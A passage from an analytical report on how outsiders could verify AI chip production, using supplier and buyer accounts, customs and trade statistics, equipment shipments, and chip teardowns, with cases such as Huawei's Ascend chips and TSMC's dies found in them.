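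Analysts also couldn't identify the buyer from the residual alone. Epoch AI already knew about the reported stockpiling when it interpreted the number, and without those reports, a large purchase by an untracked American designer would have looked the same. The result is still useful to a verifier because a purchase of more than $1 billion fits a gap in figures that analysts built mainly from other companies' accounts.

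The case also shows that an eight-week lag can be badly wrong. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but Huawei did not make that many at once. Epoch AI estimates that the remaining Samsung memory and memory smuggled in during 2025 could support another 430,000 of these chips in 2026. Huawei had also accumulated more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. A state with stocks like these can make chips for a year or two while its foreign suppliers record no sales to it, so a balance has to start with an inventory of what the state already holds.

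Suppliers' accounts can even list the wrong kind of customer. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung's memory continued to reach China after the controls took effect, attached to non-functional chips that other companies supplied. Samsung's books would show such memory as an ordinary sale to a chip business. The verifier would have to trace the memory to the next buyer to discover that the chips did not work.

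China's own memory production is the larger gap in the long run. If a state makes its own memory, processors and packaging, Korean and American accounts will contain no matching record of the transactions. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is beginning to produce HBM, and estimates of how much vary widely. Patel and colleagues expected about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* expected Chinese producers to make enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. It bases this on seven million memory dies, but the arithmetic works only if these are complete stacks. At eight dies per stack and the same 70 percent yield, seven million single dies would supply about 77,000 chips.

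### What buyers spent and installed

Cloud companies report their capital spending every quarter, and much of it goes to AI chips. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026 consisted of $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers, the companies with the largest data centers, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses.

Buyers' budgets are large enough to cover this. Epoch AI cites Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026, and its *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* puts Microsoft's outlook for its 2026 fiscal year at $190 billion. Together they average almost $98 billion a quarter, before adding Google, Meta or other buyers. But the comparison would rule out only an extreme overstatement of Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia's true sales were $10 billion higher than it reported, the extra spending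 would be hard to distinguish from money for buildings, power equipment or other companies' chips.

To get a chip count from spending, an analyst has to assume what share went to chips. Suppose a company spends $40 billion in a quarter and pays $43,200 per chip. It buys 463,000 chips if half the money goes to them, and 556,000, or 20 percent more, if 60 percent does. Companies don't publish this share, and it probably changes from quarter to quarter as they alternate between constructing buildings and filling them.

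Rising prices make the conversion less reliable. Higher component prices account for about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion budget, and Meta raised its 2026 range by $10 billion for the same reason. An analyst who divided Microsoft's full budget by the old prices would get a count 15 percent too high.

Another approach is to count the chips in known data centers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled a dataset of about 500 systems from company announcements, rankings and web searches. They estimated that it covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in March 2025, and about 15 percent of the chips owned by the largest companies. The dataset covered prominent systems better, including about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs.

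The number of chips in known data centers is a minimum for total production. If these data centers held more chips than all manufacturing states had ever declared, at least one declaration would have to be false. With 20 percent of chips in known data centers, however, the states could leave out almost four-fifths of their chips without being contradicted. A more complete register of data centers would make this a much better test, though it would still miss chips in transit, in server makers' warehouses or waiting for a building with enough power.

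### Which comparisons are independent

Many of these figures start from the same revenue data. Epoch AI, for example, estimates demand for parts by multiplying its revenue-based count of Nvidia's chips by the quantity of parts in each chip. Because this demand figure is derived from the sales estimate, it can test that estimate only when compared with a supply figure from another source. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes such comparisons as a check on its sales model.

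| Comparison | Independent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Memory makers' HBM revenue with Nvidia's chip sales | Mostly: different companies in different countries keep the records | Memory prices and market shares are estimates |
| CoWoS capacity with chip sales | Partly: equipment makers are separate companies | Their information often comes from TSMC |
| Nvidia's inventory with its revenue | No: both come from Nvidia | A false set of books could distort both |
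| Cloud companies' spending with Nvidia's revenue | Yes | Spending covers far more than chips |
| Known data centers with total chip sales | Yes, as a minimum | Low coverage |
| Google's spending with the estimated number of TPUs | Partly | Epoch AI already uses the growth of Google's spending to estimate its TPU purchases |

Agreement with other analysts is hard to place in this table because its value as evidence depends on their sources. JPMorgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI's figure is 187,000. For AMD in 2025, their estimates are 52,000 and 55,000 respectively. If JPMorgan got its figures from packaging suppliers, the match is good evidence for Epoch AI's sales estimates. If it started from Nvidia's and AMD's revenue, the match shows only that the two models use similar assumptions about chip size and yield. A verifier would have to ask JPMorgan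 which source it used.

The H20 comparison has a similar uncertainty. Epoch AI treats the press reports of 600,000 to 700,000 stranded chips as support for its cost model. The reports are good support if the number came from someone who knew Nvidia's inventory, but not if it came from an analyst who divided the same write-down by a similar cost per chip.

Records that the companies already have could make the memory link much stronger. A memory maker's delivery notes give the number of stacks, their type and the customer, so a verifier with access to them would not need to estimate prices or market shares. The main unknowns would be packaging losses and stock, and TSMC's records could help with both. IFP proposes that the US government put similar questions to suppliers when it reviews licenses to export chips to China, asking TSMC how fully its production and packaging lines are running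 and memory makers how much of their capacity they have already committed. Because these suppliers serve several chip designers at once, they can provide information about competitors that an applicant such as Nvidia can't.

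## Customs records and equipment shipments

A memory maker's delivery notes are private, but Korean HBM shipped to Taiwan for packaging passes through customs in both places, and both governments publish monthly totals. Other states can read these totals without the chipmaker's help. The same is true for servers leaving Taiwan and most of the equipment arriving there.

### What customs offices write down

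For each shipment, the trader reports a product code, a value, a weight or number of units, and the partner country. Statistical offices add up the reports by month. The codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), and their first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every country. Governments can add more digits, and US codes have ten in total.

| Goods | HS code | What else the code includes |
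|---|---|---|
| Processors, including unmounted AI chips | 8542.31 | Phone and computer processors |
| Memory, including HBM | 8542.32 | All other memory chips |
| Complete servers and racks | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers |
| Boards carrying several GPUs | 8471.80 | Other computer units |
| Accelerator and graphics cards | 8473.30 | Gaming cards and other computer parts |
| Chipmaking machines | 8486.20 | Machines for older kinds of chips |

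None of these codes is specific to AI. According to ImportGenius' *Explore global trade with HS codes*, 8471.50 is for processing units "whether or not containing in the same housing" storage or input and output devices, which covers cheap office servers as well as Nvidia racks. The number of units is also a poor guide to the number of GPUs. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* put a whole Nvidia GB300 rack, with 18 trays of four GPUs each, under this code. A thousand units could therefore contain 72,000 GPUs if they were these racks, 8,000 if they were eight-GPU servers, or none if they were servers without GPUs.

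The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but it misses most of them. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, Federal Reserve Board economists De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found that imports under this code were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, probably because GPUs usually arrive mounted on cards or inside servers. They instead add up trade under codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which came to more than $272 billion worldwide in the first half of 2025, 65 percent more than a year earlier. They warn that this total includes some goods unrelated to AI and leaves out some AI goods.

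Waugh (2026) used a wider definition and found a much larger total. For the Minneapolis Fed paper *Trade in AI-Related Products*, he used a language model to select the ten-digit codes for products used in building and running AI infrastructure. These products made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025. That definition suits a study of the trade deficit, but even the three codes are too broad for counting chips.

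### Taiwan's exports, month by month

Taiwan's finance ministry publishes each month's exports by broad category around the tenth of the following month. Servers and graphics cards fall under information, communications and audiovisual products (ICT). In the table below, the September 2025 figure comes from the Taipei Times (2025), the November figure from the Taipei Times' *Exports soar 56％ year-on-year to an all-time high* (2025), and the early 2026 figure from the Taipei Times (2026). *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026) gives the October 2026 total and its growth rate, which together imply the October 2025 total. The last column divides each amount by $46,500, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for the price per GPU in a 72-GPU Blackwell rack.

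| Month | ICT exports | GPUs, if all of it were Blackwell racks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $19.3 billion | 414,000 |
| October 2025 | $27.5 billion | 592,000 |
| November 2025 | $28.4 billion | 610,000 |
| January–February 2026, monthly average | $24.1 billion | 518,000 |
| October 2026 | $47.6 billion | 1.02 million |

For comparison, the revenue method put Nvidia's sales at about 350,000 GPUs a month in the quarter to October 2025 and roughly 600,000 a month a year later. The export figures are large enough to cover Nvidia's chips in both periods, with some left over for laptops, network switches and other companies' servers. The last column is not quite an upper limit, because boards and cards cost less per GPU than finished racks, so the same money could pay for more chips. Chips that leave Taiwan unmounted are also counted in another category, electronic components.

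The monthly changes are harder to interpret. ICT exports rose 43 percent between September and October 2025, far more than Taiwan's factories could have raised their output in a month. Server makers may have been delivering racks they had been building for some time. A verifier should probably average at least three months of data before comparing the series with a declaration.

A narrower export category helps only if it covers the right products. Computing products, including servers, made up only $18.2 billion of Taiwan's $48.2 billion in ICT exports in January and February 2026. Much AI hardware leaves Taiwan as boards and cards, which companies in Mexico build into servers for American buyers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Poised to Bypass U.S. Tariffs with 60% of AI Servers* (2025) cites an estimate that about 60 percent of US server imports in 2024 came from Mexico. If Taiwan ships $1 billion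 of boards to Mexico and Mexico ships the finished servers to Texas for $1.4 billion, world trade in the three codes rises by $2.4 billion, which counts the same chips twice. To avoid this, an analyst has to count the chips when they first leave the country where they were packaged.

### Korean memory and the price problem

South Korea publishes export data faster than Taiwan. The trade ministry reported November's exports on December 1, and customs officials had released figures for the first 20 days of the month a week earlier. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026), chip exports reached $62.98 billion, up 264.9 percent from November 2025.

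TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026) reports that chip exports in April weighed 3,242 tons, 11.9 percent less than a year earlier, while revenue was rising steeply. Korean factories therefore did not make 3.6 times as many chips. 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*, gives contract prices for a shorter period. Between September and November, the price of a standard DRAM chip rose 6 percent, from $48 to $51, while the value of chip exports rose only 4 percent, so the quantity may well have been flat.

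HBM is usually tracked through a narrower Korean category, multi-chip packages. DIGITIMES used it in August 2025 to report that a growing share of Korea's HBM exports was going to Taiwan, where TSMC has its packaging lines. Filtering by destination helps separate HBM from memory for phones, which goes mostly to other countries. But the price per kilogram changes in this category too. Customs figures relayed by the technology site Wccftech put the average at $78,752 in one month of 2026, up 165.5 percent from a year earlier. If the value of these exports had doubled over that year, their weight would have fallen by about a quarter.

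An analyst also cannot estimate the number of HBM stacks by dividing the recorded weight by the weight of one stack. A stack is about 11 millimeters square and 0.7 millimeters high, and contains roughly 0.2 grams of silicon. At 36 gigabytes and $15 per gigabyte, it would sell for $540, or $2.7 million per kilogram, which is more than 30 times the average for the category. Most of the recorded weight must therefore be cheaper packages or packing material. A small shift in the mix could change the number of HBM stacks a great deal with little effect on the total weight.

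### When two countries disagree

Analysts compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, a method called mirror statistics. The declaring government does not control the partner's figures.

Export and import figures can agree well in total but differ by customs code. For July 2025, de Soyres and colleagues found that Taiwan and the United States both reported roughly $13 billion of trade in the three codes for servers, boards and cards. But the United States put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan reported more under the other two. Anyone comparing only 8471.50 would have found far more servers arriving in the United States than Taiwan reported sending, and might have mistaken the difference in classification for hidden exports.

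Sometimes the published codes are too broad for even this comparison. TrendForce describes Taiwanese trade figures that stop at the four-digit heading 8471, which covers everything from budget notebooks to Nvidia's servers. The figures show computer exports to Malaysia rising after the United States restricted chip sales to China. The timing suggests that servers may have been diverted to China, but Malaysia was also building data centers, and the figures aren't detailed enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

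Goods in transit cause another mismatch. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026) reports chip exports of $38.47 billion through November 20, so $24.5 billion, or 39 percent of the month's total, left in the last ten days. If those shipments were evenly spread and took three days to arrive, $7.4 billion of Korea's November exports would appear in other countries' December imports. Late October shipments that arrive in November offset only part of that when trade is growing.

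Values also differ. Import figures usually include freight and insurance and export figures don't, though the United States publishes its imports both ways. Freight and insurance make little difference for a rack worth over $3 million. A larger difference can arise when a company sends goods to its own subsidiary at an internal price, or when a customer supplies an assembler with chips that the assembler never buys.

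Transshipment, or sending goods through a third country, distorts comparisons of trade records the most. Singapore Customs' *Can companies producing goods in other countries export these goods to Singapore* explains that shipping a product to the United States from Singapore does not make it Singaporean, because under US rules, origin depends on where it was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to a Singapore trader and then to California, Taiwan may record an export to Singapore while the United States records an import from Taiwan. The Taiwan–US figures then don't match, even though nobody has lied.

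A fair comparison has to correct for all this first:

expected imports = (recorded exports + goods in transit at the start − goods in transit at the end + arrivals through third countries) × (1 + freight and insurance rate)

Suppose Taiwan records $10 billion of exports to the United States in a month. Goods worth $0.6 billion were in transit when the month began and $0.9 billion when it ended, another $0.5 billion arrived through third countries, and freight and insurance added 1 percent. The United States should then record $10.3 billion of imports. An analyst who didn't correct for these differences would think $300 million of exports were missing from Taiwan's records, the price of about 7,000 B300s. If the United States recorded $10.8 billion, the remaining $500 million gap would justify asking Taiwan about it. But outsiders know the transit and third-country amounts only roughly, so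 they would need to see such a gap for several months before drawing conclusions from it.

### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Company accounts also give sales by country, but these don't necessarily show where products were delivered. Until late 2025, Nvidia assigned sales to the customer's billing location. Voronoi shows that breakdown for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the next year, divides the same revenue by the location of customers' headquarters.

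| Fiscal year 2025 | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Nvidia said that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from products shipped to Singapore. That is at most $2.6 billion, or 104,000 GPUs at the $25,000 average that Jensen Huang gave for Hopper chips. The full $23.7 billion in revenue attributed to Singapore would equal 948,000 GPUs at the same price.

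The question became political in early 2025, when some people suspected that chips were being smuggled to China through Singapore. Singapore's trade minister told lawmakers that Nvidia had attributed 22 percent of one quarter's sales to Singapore, while physical deliveries there came to less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue (Fortune, 2025). The Ministry of Trade and Industry said in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) that it understood the rest had involved no shipments into the country. Large companies often have all their bills sent to one central office. Later that year Nvidia stated, as quoted in *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, that over 99 percent of the data center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. Both Nvidia and Singapore had reasons to play down smuggling, so their agreement is not strong evidence that none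 took place, but it does establish that the 22 percent was never an estimate of the chips in Singapore.

The newer method, which assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, can also mislead. Switching to it from billing location raised China's total by $7.9 billion, because some Chinese companies had received their bills elsewhere. The chips may not have gone to China, since a Chinese company can run a data center in another country. Nvidia cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters. Taiwanese companies, many of them server makers, accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, but Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of the data center portion was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

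Customs records are better here because they track goods, at least to their first stop. Someone has to inspect the site to learn whether a shipment stayed there. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern as a model for AI hardware. In this US program, officials check arms buyers before granting a license and again after delivery.

### Records of single shipments

Commercial databases sell records of individual shipments, which are more detailed than monthly totals. USImportData's *US computers Imports Data from china-taiwan under the HS Code 847141* lists the product code, a description, the quantity or weight, the port of entry and the importer's name for each shipment. If the description includes a model number, a verifier could use it to distinguish Nvidia racks from office servers, then use the importer's name to decide whose books to check next.

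But vendors can sell only the records that governments release, and these leave out many of the most important shipments. The public US records come from ships' cargo lists, so they miss goods that arrive by air, as expensive servers usually do, or by truck from Mexico. Importers can also ask the government to keep their names confidential. Records of individual shipments are also available from Mexico, India and several other countries in Latin America and Asia. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, China and the Netherlands, which include the main exporters of AI chips, HBM and lithography machines, publish only totals. A shipment from Taiwan to Japan would therefore appear in either country's published records only as part of a total. Mexican records might be the most useful for checking Taiwan's output, because they could show boards arriving from Taiwan before they are built into servers.

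### Machines as a limit on later output

Like TSMC's capital spending, sales of chipmaking machines are evidence about later output. ASML, the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell a large share of these machines and report their revenue by region. The Singapore problem affects their figures less than Nvidia's. ASML, for example, records each machine sale under the place it ships to, where its engineers help install the machine.

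These accounts show China's heavy spending on equipment in 2024. China accounted for about 36 percent of ASML's revenue that year, 37 percent of Applied Materials' in its 2024 fiscal year and 42 percent of Lam's. Tokyo Electron's share was a little over 40 percent in the year to March 2025. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put world equipment sales in 2024 at $117.1 billion and China's share at $49.6 billion, or 42 percent. The companies' fiscal years end in different months, but an error or a false report by one of them would have stood out against the others.

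Import records are a second source of data on the same purchases. A market post by AI Gossip (2025) puts Taiwan's imports of chipmaking equipment in November 2025 at $3.73 billion, up 79.5 percent from a year earlier. Because new factories take time to start production, much of that equipment would not affect output until late 2026 or 2027.

Spending alone can't be converted into wafers, but counts of a particular machine can be:

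wafers per month ≤ machines × exposures per hour × hours of operation per month ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose a state has imported ten EUV lithography machines. Each makes 150 exposures an hour and is available for 80 percent of a 720-hour month. If each wafer needs 24 exposures, the machines could process 36,000 wafers a month. With the die and packaging yields used earlier for the B300, that is enough for about 583,000 chips of its size. If the state declared 700,000 chips a month, it would have to explain where its other machines came from, but if it declared 200,000, it could be telling the truth or hiding up to 383,000 more.

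So the limit is generous, and looser in practice than the formula suggests. It depends on every machine a state has ever bought, so verifiers can learn little about it from a single year's purchases. Chinese factories probably bought some equipment early for fear of tighter export controls, as they did with HBM, and a machine bought in 2024 and left in its crate can start production in 2027. Verifiers will miss such machines if they count only equipment bought after an agreement takes effect.

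Factories can also run machines harder or use them differently. TSMC's conversion of 5 nm machines to 3 nm adds advanced capacity without any imports. A factory may instead leave machines idle. At 70 percent use, the ten EUV machines would process about 25,000 wafers a month instead of 36,000, but customs data would be the same. Chinese factories can't buy EUV machines, so they must expose the finest patterns several times with older ones. Outsiders who don't know how many exposures the factories use can't calculate the limit precisely.

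Second-hand machines are also hard to track. When a Taiwanese factory sells a ten-year-old machine to a dealer who resells it in another country, the equipment maker's accounts still show the original sale in Taiwan. Customs officers will record the export under the same code as a new machine, but at a fraction of the price. A resale between two factories in the same country leaves no public trace.

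Customs records miss the equipment that China makes for itself, and this gap is the fastest-growing one. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, cites a Chinese research firm's estimate that domestic machines make up 23 percent of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment and 35 percent of the machines installed. By that estimate, total spending is 1.3 times spending on foreign machines, and the total number of machines installed is about 1.5 times the number of foreign ones. The higher share by number suggests that domestic machines are cheaper, so their share of spending understates how far China has replaced imports.

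The gap will probably widen. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports that makers of advanced memory, processors and packaging have placed record orders with Chinese toolmakers for etching, thin-film deposition, cleaning and electroplating machines. Li does not list lithography machines, which is one reason to watch lithography imports more closely than total equipment spending. Li also says slow component deliveries could delay the toolmakers' sales. If some of those components are foreign, imports of parts might reveal growth that machine imports no longer show.

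### What never crosses a border

Customs records don't cover goods that a country makes and uses itself. Although Taiwan exports most of its chips, TSMC's wafers can travel from its processor factories to its CoWoS lines and on to a Taiwanese server maker without leaving the island, so export data covers only the last stage. The equipment makers GPTC and Scientech are also Taiwanese, so import data would miss any machines they deliver to the CoWoS lines.

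The problem is much worse for China. Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) reports that exports of integrated circuits reached $39.6 billion in October, 137.1 percent more than a year before. That total is almost useless for checking Huawei's output of Ascend chips, because most of them go to Chinese data centers. An Ascend chip with a Chinese processor and Chinese HBM, packaged on Chinese machines and installed in China, would not appear in any country's trade figures. Outsiders could still have recorded the shipment of the lithography machine that printed it, perhaps several years earlier.

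## What taking chips apart can show

An Ascend chip that stays in China may not appear in trade figures, but anyone who obtains one can cut it open. A teardown means taking a product apart to identify its parts, their makers and the manufacturing process. Teardowns by TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, led to two of the most important public discoveries about China's chip supply: a Chinese-made 7 nm processor in a Huawei phone in 2023, and TSMC-made dies in Huawei's AI chips in 2024.

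### From sample to measurement

Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (2026) goes through most of the steps for the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the chip on a process called N+3. The paper is the first public report from a laboratory that SemiAnalysis has built in Oregon.

The laboratory first needs a sample. Phones are easy to buy, but AI accelerators usually come on cards or server boards sold to businesses. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* describes an original Ascend 910 from one of Huawei's Atlas 300T accelerator cards.

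An X-ray scan shows how the dies and memory fit together. Analysts then separate the parts and read their markings. In one Mate 80 model, a part number identified the memory as a Samsung product. In another, some memory packages came from Samsung and others from the Chinese company CXMT. A CXMT package had a date code for week 45 of 2025, so nobody could have attached it to the processor before early November, though the processor die underneath may have been months older.

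Next, the analysts photograph the bare die to record its size and circuit layout. To identify the process, they cut thin slices and measure the transistors and wires under an electron microscope. The most useful measurement is pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next. A single pitch is rarely enough to identify a process. The gates that switch the transistors have a pitch of 57 nm on both SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's 6 nm process, but the lowest layer of wires has a pitch of 32.5 nm at SMIC and about 40 nm at TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner could make this comparison because they had also dissected a cheap phone processor made by TSMC.

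| Step | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray scan | Number and arrangement of dies and memory stacks | Rarely identifies a maker alone |
| Package markings | Model, supplier, week of packaging | Easy to copy |
| Die photograph | Die size and design | Two foundries can make similar designs |
| Cross-sections | Process, and usually the foundry | Few cuts, and a need for reference chips |
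| Memory markings and dimensions | Memory maker and generation | No record of who sold it to whom |

Even a good laboratory can misread a cut. One cut through the Kirin 9030 seemed to show an unusual kind of logic circuit, but a map of the chemical elements showed that the cut had gone through memory cells next to the logic. Ahmad and Wagner also warn that their smallest measurements come from only a handful of cuts and are approximate.

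### From die size to output

The die size feeds directly into a production estimate. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the area of the Ascend 910B die at 665.61 square millimeters. For a 300-millimeter wafer, the dies-per-wafer formula gives 106.2 − 25.8, or about 80 dies, which matches CSIS's own estimate.

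The simplest yield formula assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−D × S)

D is the number of defects per square centimeter, and S is now in square centimeters. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield for this die at about 20 percent, which implies 0.24 defects per square centimeter.

Suppose SMIC uses 10,000 wafers for these dies. It gets 800,000 dies, of which 160,000 work. Each of the newer Ascend 910C chips needs two working dies, so there are enough for 80,000 chips. CSIS reports that about 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging, which leaves about 60,000 accelerators.

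The yield is the weak point in this calculation. The *Financial Times* reported a yield of about 40 percent in February 2025, which would double the result to 120,000. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggests it may include dies that work at reduced performance. A teardown can't settle the disagreement, because the laboratory sees only dies that were good enough to use.

The formula magnifies small errors when analysts use it to infer the yield from a different chip on the same process. CSIS puts SMIC's yield for Huawei's phone processors at 50 to 70 percent. For a phone die of about 140 square millimeters, that range implies an Ascend yield of 4 to 18 percent.

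A change in die size matters just as much. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has moved from two dies of about 665 square millimeters to two of about 400, probably to improve yield. A wafer would hold 143 of the smaller dies, and at the same defect density 38 percent would work, giving about 54 good dies instead of 16. An analyst who kept using the old size would underestimate output by a factor of more than three.

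### The processor in Huawei's 2023 phone

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro around the end of August 2023. Its published specifications did not describe the processor's power, according to The Express Tribune's *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). TechInsights shared its findings with Reuters on September 4.

Huawei may have been using up old stock. TSMC had made the company's earlier Kirin 9000 before US export controls stopped it in September 2020. The new processor, the Kirin 9000S, had markings similar to those on chips in Huawei phones from 2020 and 2021, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process*. The Kirin 9000S and Kirin 9000 dies were also almost the same size, at 107 and 105 square millimeters.

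Examining the inside of the chip ruled this explanation out. TechInsights found features on the die that pointed to SMIC. The circuits were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those of the 5 nm process TSMC had used for the Kirin 9000. Measurements of the gates, fins (the raised strips of silicon in each transistor) and lower wires matched a 7 nm process. A teardown by Yole Group, a French research firm, also identified SMIC's 7 nm process.

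One phone was enough to show that SMIC could make such a processor for a product on general sale, without the EUV machines that China can't buy, but it did not show when SMIC had started or how many processors it could make. CSIS dates SMIC's first 7 nm production to July 2021, two years before the phone appeared.

Later teardowns tracked SMIC's progress. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* found that the next flagship phone still used the same process generation. Observers spent months guessing which of several processes was used for the Kirin 9030, until TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as N+3 that December. SemiAnalysis's laboratory reached the same conclusion from its own samples.

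### TSMC's dies in the Ascend

The second case involved a Huawei chip that was supposed to be Chinese. On October 22, 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B made by TSMC. A source quoted by The Japan Times (2024) said that TechInsights had told TSMC before publishing and that TSMC had notified the US Commerce Department.

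The discovery contradicted the belief that TSMC no longer supplied Huawei, but it did not show when TSMC had made the die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* suggested that TSMC might have made it before the controls. TSMC's order records pointed to a newer source. The die matched a design TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei.

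Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained came out over the following months. The last one in the table is from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

| Date | Published by | Dies | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CSIS | More than 2 million | Government officials |
| April 8, 2025 | Claims Journal, quoting Lennart Heim of RAND | Nearly 3 million | TSMC chips that matched Sophgo's design |
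| April 16, 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis's data, with about $500 million of wafer purchases |

Investigators learned from the teardown which design to look for, but they had to get these numbers from officials, orders or industry data. The estimates may also share sources, since the two higher figures appeared eight days apart and Heim had given CSIS feedback on its draft.

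The $500 million allows a rough check of these estimates. At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take 36,250 wafers if every die worked, which comes to about $13,800 per wafer. If a wafer cost $10,000, the money would buy 50,000 wafers with 4 million dies, and about 73 percent of the dies would have to work to reach 2.9 million. At the 41.5 percent yield that CSIS gives for Nvidia's first 7 nm GPUs from TSMC, only 1.7 million would have worked. So the higher estimates are plausible if TSMC's yield had improved considerably since 2020.

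But the $500 million may not be independent evidence either. Claims Journal had reported a week earlier that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and that the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. A $1 billion fine at that maximum would imply $500 million in transactions, so Patel and colleagues may have worked backward from the possible fine.

With two dies per Ascend 910C and a packaging yield of 75 percent, the lower estimate of 2 million dies would be enough for 750,000 accelerators, and the higher estimate of 2.9 million would be enough for almost 1.1 million.

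How long the orders went unnoticed is less clear. Heim said TSMC had made the dies "in recent years", while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* places the purchases in 2024. The dissected chip gives a minimum, because TechInsights had identified its die by about early October 2024. If TSMC needed three months to process the wafer and Huawei another ten weeks to turn the die into a finished product, TSMC must have had the order by about the end of April. The scheme therefore ran for at least five months before anyone outside exposed it. It could have run for up to four years if it began as soon as TSMC stopped supplying Huawei directly.

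The other methods had little chance of catching it. The full $500 million is only 1.5 percent of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC's accounts would have shown ordinary sales to a Chinese design company. Customs records would have shown processors going to China, as they do every month.

A year later, TechInsights took apart several samples of the newer Ascend 910C and found TSMC dies and an older generation of Korean HBM, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reports that TSMC replied that the die was the one analyzed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped production. This is consistent with Huawei drawing on a stockpile. But a die design can stay the same for years, so outsiders would need TSMC's records to confirm that it had made no more.

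### What a few samples leave open

A single chip can disprove a claim that a company never made a certain part or that a country lacks a certain process, but it can't show how common the chip is. For example, Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired used TSMC's dies. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and their later estimate of Huawei's output includes dies from both companies.

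The chance of finding at least one chip from a hidden source is:

probability = 1 − (1 − share of chips from that source)^(number of samples)

If a quarter of all Ascend chips had SMIC dies, a random sample of ten would miss them about 6 percent of the time. If an undeclared foundry supplied 1 percent of a country's accelerators, a verifier would need to take apart 299 accelerators for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one from that foundry. These figures assume random sampling, but laboratories test whatever chips they can get. Ten chips from one dealer may all come from the same batch, in which case testing all ten reveals little more than testing one.

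A large sample of chips could still miss a hidden factory that used the same process as a declared one. Analysts can use cross-sections to identify the process, and from that the company, but not the building where a chip was made. In China, the company is also becoming harder to identify. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another foundry group, Hua Hong. If Hua Hong copies them closely, an analyst who finds N+3 features in a chip may no longer be able to tell which company made it.

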